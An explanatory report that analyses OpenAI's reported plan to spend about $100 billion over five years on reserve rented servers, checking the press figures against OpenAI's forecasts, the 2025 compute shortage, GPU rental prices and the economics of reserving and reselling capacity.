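# OpenAI's reported $100 billion plan to rent reserve cloud servers

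## What the September 2025 report said and how its figures fit together

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rents most of the computers its products run on. In September 2025 the technology press reported that it planned to spend about $100 billion over five years renting reserve servers for demand it could not foresee. This was in addition to the $350 billion OpenAI already expected to spend on rented servers from 2025 through 2030. The public knows of the plan only through journalists' accounts of private projections and conversations with shareholders.

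The money would buy *compute*, or processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. OpenAI needs compute for *training*, which produces a model, and for *inference*, which runs the finished model each time somebody uses it. Training needs grow with the company's research ambitions, while inference needs are harder to predict because they grow with the number of users and the amount of work each request takes.

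OpenAI has mostly rented servers from cloud providers, companies such as Microsoft or Oracle that rent out machines in their own data centres, rather than buying chips and housing them itself. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, a guide from the AI computing research group Epoch AI, says that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. For 2024, Epoch AI treated OpenAI's cloud bill as the cost of all its compute. Renting avoids the upfront cost of chips and buildings, but the rent also has to cover the provider's profit. To reduce its dependence on renting, OpenAI planned to put nearly $100 billion into its own data centres and custom chips by 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. The $100 billion for rented reserve servers is separate from that sum and from the investment of up to $100 billion in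 OpenAI that the chipmaker Nvidia announced days later.

The press called the reserve "backup servers", meaning servers beyond those OpenAI expected to need. The phrase is slightly confusing because "backup" in computing usually means a copy of data kept in case the original fails.

### The article and its sources

The news site The Information published Sri Muppidi's *OpenAI to Spend $100 Billion on Backup Servers for AI Breakthroughs* on 19 September 2025. Without a subscription, readers can see only the headline and an opening about OpenAI's shortage of compute. In a companion item on the site's public list of Muppidi's work, The Information put projected server rentals through 2030 at $450 billion, including roughly $100 billion for backup.

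*OpenAI to spend $100 billion over five years on backup servers*, a Reuters summary of the report by Kachwala and Bajwa, gives $350 billion for the core rental plan and an average of about $85 billion a year for server rentals over the next five years, including the reserve. It attributes the $100 billion figure to company executives' discussions with shareholders and the $85 billion figure to the company's private projections. Gill (2025), in *OpenAI Plans Additional $100 Billion In Server Spending To Ease Compute Crunch*, says the executives spoke with "some of its shareholders". OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

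A second newsroom later reported nearly the same figure. Smith's Fortune article, *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (2025), summarised financial documents that OpenAI had shared with investors that summer and that The Wall Street Journal had obtained. It mentions almost $100 billion for backup data-centre capacity to cover unforeseen demand from future products and research. It is therefore fairly safe to believe that OpenAI gave investors such a number. This is weaker evidence that OpenAI will spend the money, since both newsrooms may have been working from the same investor material.

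The summaries do not name the cloud providers that would supply the reserve or give a yearly schedule. They also omit the contract terms, so the reserve could consist of servers that OpenAI must pay for even if it doesn't use them, options to rent more later, or projected spending with no supplier arranged.

These gaps matter because projections and commitments are different. A *projection* is a company's internal, non-binding forecast of its spending, while a *commitment* is spending promised to a supplier under a contract, though the terms may allow delay or exit. The $350 billion and the $100 billion are both projections, but OpenAI's agreement with Oracle is a commitment. Built In's *OpenAI Signs $300B Cloud Deal With Oracle to Expand Stargate Data Centers* (2025), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes a contract for $300 billion of computing power over five years,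 starting in 2027.

The $450 billion projection presumably includes the payments due to Oracle by 2030, since they are for rented servers, so adding the Oracle contract to it would count that money twice. Tunguz, an investor who later estimated how OpenAI's contract spending would be divided by year, assigned about $205 billion of the Oracle money to 2027 through 2030, though he calls his schedule a guess. If it is close, the Oracle contract would account for more than half of the core rental plan. It is unknown whether OpenAI counted any of Oracle's capacity as reserve.

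Projections also move quickly. By mid-2026 OpenAI's projected compute spending through 2030 stood at around $750 billion, according to OODAloop (2026).

### Do the rental figures add up?

What follows is arithmetic on the reported figures, and none of it comes from OpenAI or The Information.

The core plan and the reserve add up to $450 billion. The reported average of $85 billion a year covers the next five years, for a total of $425 billion. The figures agree exactly if those five years are 2026 through 2030 and the remaining $25 billion falls in 2025. Spread over all six years from 2025 through 2030, the average is $75 billion a year.

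$25 billion is too high for 2025. Smith reports that OpenAI expected to spend roughly $22 billion that year in total, including salaries. Mordi puts the company's 2025 compute costs at $15 billion, though in a brief secondary summary that deserves some caution. The accounts for the year, which record actual spending, suggest a slightly higher figure. TechSpot reports a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, probably in large part for inference, and $10.59 billion of research and development spending that went to Microsoft. Together these come to about $18 billion, although neither item is purely server rental and OpenAI had other suppliers.

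Rounding is enough to explain the gap. If OpenAI expected to pay $15 billion in 2025, the remaining $435 billion averages $87 billion a year; if it expected to pay $20 billion, the average is $86 billion. A reporter could fairly call either one "about $85 billion". The published figures are therefore consistent with one another, but they can't give a precise 2025 rental bill, because each $1 billion of rounding in the average shifts the amount left over for 2025 by $5 billion.

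The reserve adds about 29% to the core plan and makes up 22% of the total. Spread evenly, it comes to $20 billion a year, more than OpenAI's expected revenue in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans $100 billion in extra spending on reserve servers* says total spending of $85 billion a year is nearly half of what Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle together earned in 2024. The 2024 figure must refer to their income from cloud services, since their overall sales were many times larger.

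### What $20 billion a year would rent

The industry measures big data centres by the electrical power they draw, in gigawatts, and OpenAI's contract with Oracle can be used to estimate a rough price per gigawatt. On 23 September 2025, OpenAI (2025) described an agreement with Oracle for up to 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, in a partnership worth more than $300 billion over five years. That is about $60 billion a year, or about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. At this price, $20 billion a year would rent about 1.5 gigawatts.

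OpenAI's total data-centre capacity reached about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026). The spare servers alone would equal nearly four fifths of that capacity.

The conversion could be off by a factor of two. The newsletter article *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute* repeats an earlier figure from The Wall Street Journal, $30 billion a year for the same 4.5 gigawatts. At that price the reserve would be 3 gigawatts instead of 1.5. The 2025 figures fit the higher price better. If capacity tripled to 1.9 gigawatts over the year, it averaged perhaps 1.25 gigawatts. Compute costs of $15 billion to $18 billion would then be $12 billion to $14 billion per gigawatt. This check is crude, but it makes 1.5 gigawatts the better guess. A provider might also charge a different rate for reserve capacity than for servers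 in steady use.

### The plan beside OpenAI's other forecasts

Two weeks before the article on reserve servers, Muppidi had reported OpenAI's updated financial forecasts. The company expected its cash burn, the amount by which cash spent exceeds cash received, to total $115 billion from 2025 through 2029. According to The Information, this was about $80 billion more than the company had forecast in the first quarter of 2025. OpenAI expected revenue to grow from $13 billion in 2025 to roughly $200 billion in 2030. *OpenAI projects $100 billion spend on backup servers, The Information reports* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, adds that the company did not expect positive cash flow until 2030.

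The Decoder published the forecasts year by year. The last column below is this report's own calculation. It subtracts cash flow from revenue, assuming for simplicity that OpenAI collects its revenue as cash in the same year.

| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Cash flow ($ billion) | Implied total spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | −9 | 22 |
| 2026 | 30 | −17 | 47 |
| 2027 | 60 | −35 | 95 |
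| 2028 | 100 | −47 | 147 |
| 2029 | 145 | −8 | 153 |
| 2030 | 200 | +38 | 162 |

The 2025 result matches the $22 billion of total spending in Smith's article, which is some evidence that the method works. The implied spending over the six years totals $626 billion.

Although the schedule is missing, the figures in the table imply that rentals must start well below their average and climb steeply towards the end of the decade. Even without the reserve, the core plan averages around $65 billion a year from 2026 onwards, but OpenAI expected to spend only $47 billion in 2026 on all its costs combined. Later evidence fits this. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year. Much of the five-year total therefore falls in the later years, about which OpenAI knew least when it made the forecast.

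*OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029* (Wong, 2025), a Bloomberg summary from that month, says that OpenAI expected to spend more than $150 billion on "computing costs" from 2025 through 2030, less than half of the $350 billion that The Information gave for server rentals over the same period. Wong does not define the term, but The Decoder's summary of the same article applies the figure to inference alone, which probably explains the difference. If the $350 billion core plan covers both inference and training, it leaves up to $200 billion for training and other research. The same forecasts put training costs at over $9 billion in 2025 and perhaps $19 billion in 2026.

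### Is the reserve part of the $115 billion?

The Decoder claims that the server investments, including the reserve, raise the expected cash outflow through 2029 to $115 billion. The $115 billion figure appeared two weeks before anyone reported the reserve. This timing counts against the claim but doesn't disprove it, because OpenAI could have included the reserve in its forecast before journalists heard of it.

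There is little evidence that the reserve produced the $115 billion burn forecast. Spending $20 billion a year on it from 2026 through 2029 would total $80 billion, exactly the amount by which the forecast had grown, but the increase was not spread evenly. Forecast burn rose by about $9 billion for 2026, $15 billion for 2027, $36 billion for 2028 and $20 billion for 2029. At the time, The Information attributed the increase to the computing costs of developing AI and to other data-centre expenses, and an earlier article in The Decoder cited training, inference and OpenAI's own server infrastructure. Neither mentioned a reserve.

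A weaker version, that the $115 billion already includes the reserve, is harder to judge. Smith's article gives the backup figure alongside forecasts from the summer's investor documents. If the figure also comes from those documents, OpenAI had planned the reserve before the September forecasts became public, which would support this version. But Smith does not explicitly attribute the figure to the documents, and Fortune notes that it used generative AI for the article's first draft, so the figure's exact placement is weak evidence of its source.

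The spending totals, however, suggest that the $626 billion excludes the reserve. Subtracting $450 billion for rented servers and nearly $100 billion for OpenAI's own data centres and chips would leave about $76 billion for staff, marketing and everything else over six years, at a company that expected revenue of $200 billion by the end. Without the reserve, the remainder is a more comfortable $176 billion. The tighter budget is still possible, particularly if some of the data-centre money came from partners or lenders. Executives also told shareholders that the reserve could earn revenue not yet in the projections, which at least suggests that they thought of it as an addition to the main forecast.

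It seems somewhat more likely that the $115 billion excluded at least part of the reserve, but the public figures are not enough to confirm this. If it excluded the whole reserve and OpenAI spread the cost evenly, the company would burn up to $80 billion more through 2029, for a total of about $195 billion before any income from the extra servers.

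## Why OpenAI wanted spare servers

According to Kachwala and Bajwa, OpenAI's executives wanted the reserve for research breakthroughs and surges in product usage. The company had been through a surge six months earlier, so that use is less speculative than the research one.

### The image surge of March 2025

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI released a new image generator in ChatGPT. Within days, social media filled up with pictures redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. OpenAI had planned to offer the feature to both free and paying users. But on 26 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that images were far more popular than expected and that free users would have to wait, as Windows Central reported.

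A day later he posted that "our GPUs are melting" (GPUs are the chips that do most of the computing for AI) and announced temporary limits on how many images a user could make in a given time. As Nolan (2025) notes in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral image-generation AI is 'melting' OpenAI's GPUs*, he did not say how strict the limits were. He said free users would soon get three images a day and that he hoped the limits wouldn't last long.

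Usage kept climbing anyway. On Monday 31 March, a million people signed up for ChatGPT within an hour, according to *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025). The original ChatGPT took five days to reach a million. By 1 April, about a week after the launch, OpenAI had opened image generation to every free user, NE Herald reported. Free users still faced limits, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*.

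Altman also warned that new releases would be late and the service sometimes slow. He asked anyone with GPU capacity "in 100k chunks" to call, NDTV reported. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2024 was equivalent to 386,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If Altman meant H100s, a single chunk would have increased that total by about a quarter.

In the image generator's first week, more than 130 million people made over 700 million images, an average of more than 1,100 a second, according to OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025). Altman said in a May interview, covered in Windows Central's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect*, that OpenAI borrowed compute from its researchers and slowed down other features to keep up.

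Customers could see this rationing, so it is better evidence of a shortage than executives' statements to investors. But the worst of it seems to have lasted a week or two, and the reserve plan runs for five years. One viral feature can't justify renting that much capacity unless such surges happen often or the new users stay.

### Launches held back

OpenAI had been rationing compute before the image generator came out. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, which Altman called "a giant, expensive model", to subscribers on its top plan only. He had wanted to include the cheaper Plus plan at the same time, but the company was "out of GPUs", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says his company is 'out of GPUs'*. In August he said that OpenAI had better models than the newly launched GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them (Fortune, 2025).

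In September, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, described the same problem to investors at a Goldman Sachs conference. She said the company was "massively compute constrained", so it regularly delayed new features or models and deliberately made some products slower. The Information's article on the reserve, published a week later, opened with the image surge and her remarks.

Friar's remarks are only partly an argument for a reserve, because she was describing a chronic shortage, and the obvious remedy for that is more ordinary capacity.

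### How a research result could use up servers

The executives also believed that unforeseen technical advances could sharply raise OpenAI's compute needs, according to *OpenAI projects $100 billion spend on backup servers, The Information reports*.

Researchers usually try an idea on small models first. If it looks promising, they need more and larger experiments to find out whether it still works at scale. Companies at the frontier have many plausible ideas and must spend heavily on experiments to learn which ones work. Epoch AI found that final training runs, the ones that produce a released model, account for only a small share of OpenAI's research and development compute. If an idea survives, the company will want to use it in a full training run, perhaps a bigger one than it had planned. Then it has to serve the finished model to users, and OpenAI ran out of GPUs at that stage with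 GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. A run ten times as large, on the same chips and in the same time, would need roughly 400,000 to a million H100s. That is more than OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2024, and about a quarter to three fifths of the 1.74 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for the end of 2025. A tenfold increase is a reasonable assumption because OpenAI has historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, although Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 was an exception.

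The reserve would be about the right size for such a run. If its roughly 1.5 gigawatts provided as much computing power per gigawatt as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, it would be equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s.

New data centres would open too late to help. At a panel in Davos in January 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building AI for the Long Term* (2026), Peng Xiao described a campus his company, G42, is building in Abu Dhabi. The project has more than 7,000 construction workers and no trouble with permits, yet at its pace of about 250 megawatts a quarter, 1.5 gigawatts takes a year and a half. Michael Intrator, who runs the cloud provider CoreWeave, told the same panel that a site that once employed 100 electricians, 80 of them experts, now employs 2,000 but still has only 80 experts. *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, an article by 鲍 and 张 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn,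 reports that the chip designer Broadcom also expects land, power and buildings to determine when capacity comes into use.

So OpenAI has to arrange capacity well before it knows whether it will need it. That is a good reason to order early, but it applies equally to the core rental plan.

### Moving servers between research and products

In March 2025 OpenAI already had a reserve of sorts in its researchers' servers. How much it can borrow from them depends on how it divides its compute between research and inference. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, including training, and about $2 billion on compute for inference. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the 2025 split was roughly even. Both estimates are approximate because they rest on reported figures, and the 2024 figures come from investor documents that included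 projections for the last quarter.

Borrowing works because ordinary GPUs can both train models and answer users' requests. But in a large training run, many thousands of chips share one calculation and constantly exchange results, so they need to sit close together on a very fast network. Friar said at Davos that OpenAI has a whole team to make sure its data centres suit such runs, down to the cooling and the way the machines connect. A single user's request needs far fewer chips. A cluster built for training can therefore answer users' requests, but servers scattered across several providers can't easily train a large model. They could still run smaller experiments.

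Specialised chips make switching harder still. Friar told the panel that OpenAI had finished designing its own inference-only chip and would also use fast-responding chips from Cerebras for a premium coding product. 鲍 and 张 report that Broadcom plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's first custom chip in its 2027 financial year. If this is the chip Friar described, OpenAI will soon have a block of capacity that is of little use for training and equals about two thirds of its total at the end of 2025.

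A reserve meant for both purposes would therefore have to consist of large, well-connected clusters of general-purpose chips. Press accounts of the plan do not mention such a requirement. Even then, OpenAI could not use the same servers for both purposes at once. Following up on a breakthrough might occupy them for months, and the resulting model might set off the next surge in usage.

### Would the servers stay spare?

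If OpenAI is always short of compute, it will be tempted to use any new server as soon as it arrives. In February 2025, with hundreds of thousands of GPUs on order, Altman was "pretty sure" that users would use every one, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-4.5 to Pro users only*.

According to 鲍 and 张, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that supply could meet only about 70% of demand. That means customers wanted around 43% more than they could get. If OpenAI's own shortfall were that large, everyday demand would use up the whole reserve, which adds only 29% to the core plan, and the company would still be short. This is only an illustration, because Huang sells the chips and was speaking about the whole market.

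The reserve would differ from a larger core plan only if OpenAI had some way to free up the servers when it needed them. OpenAI could leave them idle, which seems unlikely for a company burning this much cash. It could fill them with work it can pause when demand surges, such as low-priority experiments. Or it could pay providers for the right to call on more servers at short notice. None of the published summaries describes such an arrangement. The Decoder lists future model training among the reserve's purposes, but OpenAI also uses its ordinary servers for that.

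A more charitable reading is that the reserve protects OpenAI in case its core plan turns out to be too small. On this reading, the servers would never need to stand idle, and a shortage in 2025 would be consistent with the plan because the core capacity was supposed to end it. This is probably the most sensible interpretation, since most of the rental spending falls late in the decade. OpenAI's later purchases also look like ordinary expansion. In November 2026 it was still adding long-term capacity, with a reported six-year deal for 457 megawatts (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

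The forecast could also be too high. Friar said at Davos that a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) had cost about $33 with GPT-4 and nine cents with the small model GPT-5 mini. The two models are not equivalent, but if costs fall much faster than usage grows, OpenAI could end up with servers it doesn't need. Intrator argued that efficiency creates demand. He said that when the Chinese company DeepSeek showed it could build a strong model cheaply, every one of his clients called to demand more GPUs. His business is renting out GPUs, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) supports his claim. It reported that in April 2026 usage was growing faster than costs were falling, and total spending was still going up.

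### Did the shortage last?

OpenAI's executives still described a shortage of computing capacity after the company tripled it in 2025. Around New Year, Greg Brockman said in a company video that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to launch features and invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. At Davos a few weeks later, Friar called compute "the binding constraint". She said that with more of it, OpenAI would have had more products and revenue and finished its most advanced models six, 12 or even 18 months sooner. 鲍 and 张 report that in September 2026 DealBook, the business newsletter of The New York Times, quoted an unnamed person familiar with OpenAI's figures as saying the company still felt very short of compute.

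These claims all come from people with a reason to make them. OpenAI was raising enormous sums to pay for compute, so it would naturally describe demand as close to unlimited. Outsiders also cannot check Friar's claim about lost months. When the Davos moderator raised the concern that OpenAI and its suppliers were financing one another's sales, Friar rejected any suggestion that demand wasn't real. She was sitting beside representatives of a cloud provider, a data-centre developer and an investment firm, all of which stood to gain from the same view.

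Some independent support comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. The estimate covers the whole industry, but OpenAI is unlikely to be an exception. Together with the visible rationing of 2025, it makes a continuing shortage quite likely.

How much computing power the shortage justifies buying is harder to say, because it depends on what OpenAI charges. Friar told the panel that 95% of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. People will nearly always want more of a free service than a company can supply, and researchers can always think of another experiment. Even people inside OpenAI who agreed that compute was scarce did not necessarily agree on how much to spend on it. By July 2026, cloud spending had become a source of tension between Altman and Friar, according to OODAloop. By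 December, OpenAI was reportedly missing its internal revenue targets (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users*). The missed targets cast some doubt on the idea that paying demand is unlimited, although a company without enough servers may also have less to sell.

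## What reserve servers cost and how they could earn money

Renting servers ahead of need usually lowers the price per hour, but the customer normally has to pay even when they sit idle. A reserve makes financial sense only if the savings and extra sales exceed the rent on servers that OpenAI ends up not needing. OpenAI has not published terms for its reserve, so the best guide to its cost is the wider rental market in 2026.

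### Renting early and renting late

The largest AI companies mostly rent for four or five years at a time, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, a market report by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps arrange rentals. These contracts cover clusters of at least 50 megawatts, which is enough to power about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. On-demand rental requires no long commitment, and the provider posts a fixed price that it rarely changes.

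Multi-year commitments cost 25% to 50% less than on-demand rental, according to IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) puts the mid-2026 price of renting a GB300 at $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 an hour on a six-year fixed-price contract.

That comparison overstates the savings from the long contract. Nishball and colleagues expect the one-year price to fall as newer chips arrive, and they think a provider renting year by year should average only slightly more than $4.00 over the six years. If, hypothetically, the average were $4.20, the last five years would average about $3.70, and a customer locked in at $4.00 would be overpaying in those years. But such forecasts have been wrong before. The one-year price of the older H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in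 March 2026, although most of the industry had expected it to drop.

Price matters less when no servers are available. SemiAnalysis found in spring 2026 that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and that customers had already booked everything due to open before August or September. Some were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200 chips on Amazon's spot market, where Amazon can take the machines back. SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, and half had none left. At $4.00 an hour each, the reserve's average budget of $20 billion a year would rent about 570,000 GB300s, far more than OpenAI could have found at short notice.

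### Who pays for an idle server

Long contracts are usually *take-or-pay*, meaning the customer pays for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. Providers borrow heavily to buy chips, and lenders want someone creditworthy to have promised to cover the rent. On a one-year contract, the provider has to find another customer when the year ends, and it charges more for that risk. Nishball and colleagues report that in 2026 some providers also wanted up to 100% of a one-year contract's value in advance. Prepayments above 20% had begun to appear in contracts of four years or more, where they used to be unusual.

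An Nvidia scheme gives a rough price for insurance against idle machines. Nvidia promises a provider a minimum rent and takes a share of whatever the provider earns above it. In an example that Nishball and colleagues modelled, the minimum is $3.68 an hour in the first year and the provider charges customers $6.75. Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, or $1.23 an hour. Over six years, its share comes to about 18% of the provider's revenue.

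A deal between Anthropic and SpaceX suggests how a more flexible lease might work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Anthropic handed back rented chips and that SpaceX cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, presumably per chip per hour. He also mentions a 90-day notice. If that was the notice Anthropic had to give, it had paid a lot for the freedom to leave, and SpaceX had to find a new use for the machines.

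If OpenAI's reserve consists of take-or-pay contracts, OpenAI bears the whole risk of idle servers. If it consists of options to rent more later, the providers bear much of that risk and would presumably charge a fee for it.

### When one more server is worth reserving

The *newsvendor* rule from operations research shows how these prices affect the decision. Suppose a reserved server-hour costs *c*, the same hour bought late costs *p*, and an unused hour resells for *s*, where *s* < *c* < *p*. Let *q* be the chance that OpenAI needs the hour.

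If OpenAI reserves the hour, it pays *c* and gets *s* back whenever it doesn't need it, so the expected cost is *c* − (1 − *q*)*s*. If it waits, the expected cost is *qp*. Reserving is at least as cheap when

*q* ≥ (*c* − *s*) / (*p* − *s*).

If no capacity is available late, *p* is the revenue OpenAI loses for each missing hour. The table applies the rule to invented prices, with a reserved hour priced at $2.

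| If OpenAI has not reserved the hour | Resale price of an unused hour | Chance of need that justifies reserving |
|---|---|---|
| It rents late for $3 | $1 | 50% |
| It rents late for $3 | Nothing | 67% |
| It loses $6 of revenue | Nothing | 33% |

The chance in the rule is the chance that OpenAI will need one more server beyond those already reserved, and it shrinks as the reserve grows. OpenAI might be 80% sure of needing the first thousand spare servers and only 10% sure of needing the last thousand. So even if reserving some servers is worthwhile, spending $100 billion on them may not be.

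At mid-2026 GB300 prices of $4.00 reserved and $6.75 on a one-year contract, the threshold is 59% without resale. It would fall to 34% if unused hours resold for $2.60. These thresholds apply only to the first year. Once the one-year price drops below $4.00, waiting to rent is cheaper, and the reserve is useful only as protection against a shortage.

### Are the servers "monetizable"?

According to Kachwala and Bajwa, OpenAI's executives called the reserve servers "monetizable" because a research breakthrough or a surge in usage would bring in revenue not yet in the company's projections. The Investing.com summary, *OpenAI projects $100 billion spend on backup servers, The Information reports*, says executives told this to "at least one observer". Neither summary gives an amount or a date for the extra revenue.

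The reserve's rent averages $20 billion a year, so it would have to bring in that much extra revenue each year to break even, before any other costs. OpenAI's total revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, but the plan runs to 2030, and OpenAI expected to be far larger by then. Its September 2025 forecasts add up to $535 billion of revenue from 2026 through 2030, so the reserve would cover its $100 billion rent if it let OpenAI beat that already steep forecast by about 19%.

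OpenAI's gross margin was 33% in 2025, so it earned about $1.50 in revenue for each dollar of direct costs, which were mostly for inference. If reserve servers earned at the same rate when busy, they would have to be busy about two thirds of the time to cover their rent. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expects margins of 52% to 67% in the coming years. At 67%, the servers would need to be busy a third of the time, as in the table's last row.

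The claim that the reserve servers are "monetizable" therefore depends heavily on better margins, which OpenAI doesn't fully control. *The Long-term Reality of Hyperscalers*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, argues that richer competitors can use profits from their other businesses to keep prices low. Its example is Google's parent, Alphabet, which it says also has lower costs.

Free users drove much of the demand behind the March 2025 limits. A surge like that raises costs at once but brings in subscription revenue only if some of those users later pay. Fortune (2025) describes another internal measure, the "compute margin", which counts only the cost of running models for paying users. It improved in 2025 while the overall gross margin fell, perhaps because serving free users took up a growing share of costs.

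The research half of the claim is harder to test. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"* reports that Altman called compute the "literal key" to revenue growth in a blog post about Nvidia's planned investment. He suggested ten gigawatts might let AI work out how to cure cancer or tutor every student on Earth. Either would be enormously valuable, but OpenAI might not collect much of that value, or might collect it only after the rent was due.

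### What buying late cost in 2025

OpenAI's costs in 2025 are the best evidence for a reserve. Inference cost $8.4 billion, compared with the $6.6 billion OpenAI had forecast that summer. Its gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33%, below its target of 46%, according to The Information. OpenAI largely blamed expensive compute it had to buy "at the last minute" when demand exceeded its expectations, in The Information's words as quoted by MBI Deep Dives.

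The size of the miss is less certain than its direction. Inference costs of $8.4 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion would leave a margin of 36%, so the 33% figure probably includes a few hundred million dollars of other costs. TechSpot reports a lower cost of revenue in OpenAI's accounts, $7.5 billion, which would put the margin at about 43%. OpenAI evidently classifies some costs differently in its accounts than in the figures it gives investors.

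None of this shows that a $100 billion reserve would pay for itself. The $1.8 billion overrun came from both higher prices and heavier use, and OpenAI would have had to pay for the heavier use under any contract. Even if reserving earlier could have prevented the entire overrun, the savings would have equaled only 9% of the reserve's average annual rent.

The revenue figures are harder to reconcile with the executives' claim. OpenAI beat its 2025 revenue forecast by just $100 million, The Decoder reports. Unexpected demand helped push inference costs $1.8 billion over the forecast. OpenAI might have lost subscribers if it had turned more people away, so the extra servers may have been worth more than $100 million. But a surge in usage doesn't guarantee a matching rise in sales.

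The overrun gives some support to the size of the reserve. It was 27% of the inference forecast, and the reserve adds a similar 29% to the core rental plan. If OpenAI kept underestimating its needs by that much, it could use the whole reserve. But the core plan probably also pays for training, which OpenAI can postpone more easily than a customer's request. The newsvendor rule also requires an estimate of how likely the same error is in 2029, and one year's error is weak evidence of that.

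### Selling unused capacity

OpenAI could recover some of its rent by selling capacity to others. In a post that CIOL dates to 6 November 2025, Altman wrote that the company was looking at ways to "more directly sell compute capacity to other companies (and people)", according to TelcoNews' *Is OpenAI planning an AI cloud to rival AWS, Azure & Google?* (2025). Friar had already discussed letting other companies use OpenAI's data centres that August, in an interview covered by PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Letting Other Companies Tap Its Data Centers*, although TelcoNews calls Altman's post the first public sign of such a plan. Altman described only what OpenAI might do, and he did not mention the reserve. OpenAI may also need a provider's permission to sublet servers it rents.

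By May 2026 OpenAI was selling a related product called Guaranteed Capacity. Customers commit to one, two or three years of access to compute and get larger discounts for longer terms, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *OpenAI*. This moves some of the risk of weak demand from OpenAI to its customers. However, OpenAI cannot use capacity it has promised to a customer for a surge in demand or a research breakthrough, unless the contract lets it take that capacity back.

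Reselling was easy in the spring of 2026, when SemiAnalysis heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting them. By late November there was a sudden oversupply, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. In early December, brokers described AI startups quietly trying to offload rented capacity, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

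*Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026), a summary in a minor outlet, adds that one well-known startup was reselling compute although it earned tens of millions of dollars a month. That startup can't be OpenAI, which was already taking in $1 billion a month in July 2025. Faisal relays an earlier report that rents on some long leases had fallen by 30% to 40% within a few weeks. Published price indexes held fairly steady, but they mostly cover specialist GPU providers and leave out much of the market. Faisal also writes that Anthropic had taken on surplus SpaceX capacity, which fits Parekh's account only if Anthropic gave up some chips and rented others.

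One weakness in the case for resale is that OpenAI would have the most to sell when demand for AI was disappointing, and other companies would probably be selling then too. The newsvendor rule should therefore use the resale price in a weak market, which may be far below what an unused server fetches in an ordinary year. Selling a reserve as large as OpenAI's, perhaps half a million chips, would lower the price further.

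### The danger of misjudging demand

OpenAI could also use spare servers for research. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a simplified example of how that affects a company's finances. A company spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half of it for training. The other half serves customers who pay $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. But the company has to order the compute before it knows the demand. If customers buy less than expected, more of the servers go to research and the profit shrinks. In his example, a one-third drop in revenue would eliminate the profit.

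In the newsvendor rule, *s* can stand for the value of research instead of a resale price. If OpenAI values an hour of research at $1.90, a reserved hour costs $2, and renting late still costs $3, the threshold falls to 9%. Almost any reserve then looks worthwhile, which may be close to how OpenAI's executives saw it. Amodei objects that each extra dollar of research compute brings less than the last. Research also doesn't produce cash in time to pay the rent.

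A more serious limitation is that the rule compares average costs and ignores the possibility of bankruptcy. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said that if he bought compute for $1 trillion of annual revenue and only $800 billion arrived, "no hedge on Earth" could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. Reaching $1 trillion a year late would be enough to cause this. A company in that position should reserve less than the rule implies, by an amount that depends on how well it can finance its contracts.

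Amodei was defending his own company's strategy and criticising competitors for reckless spending, so his account is hardly neutral. He admits that buying less may leave Anthropic unable to serve all its customers. Buying less didn't protect the company's margins in 2025 either. The Information reports that Anthropic expected a gross margin of 40% that year, 10 percentage points below an earlier goal, and that higher inference costs were a main cause there too.

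## How analysts judged the spending and how OpenAI's forecasts changed

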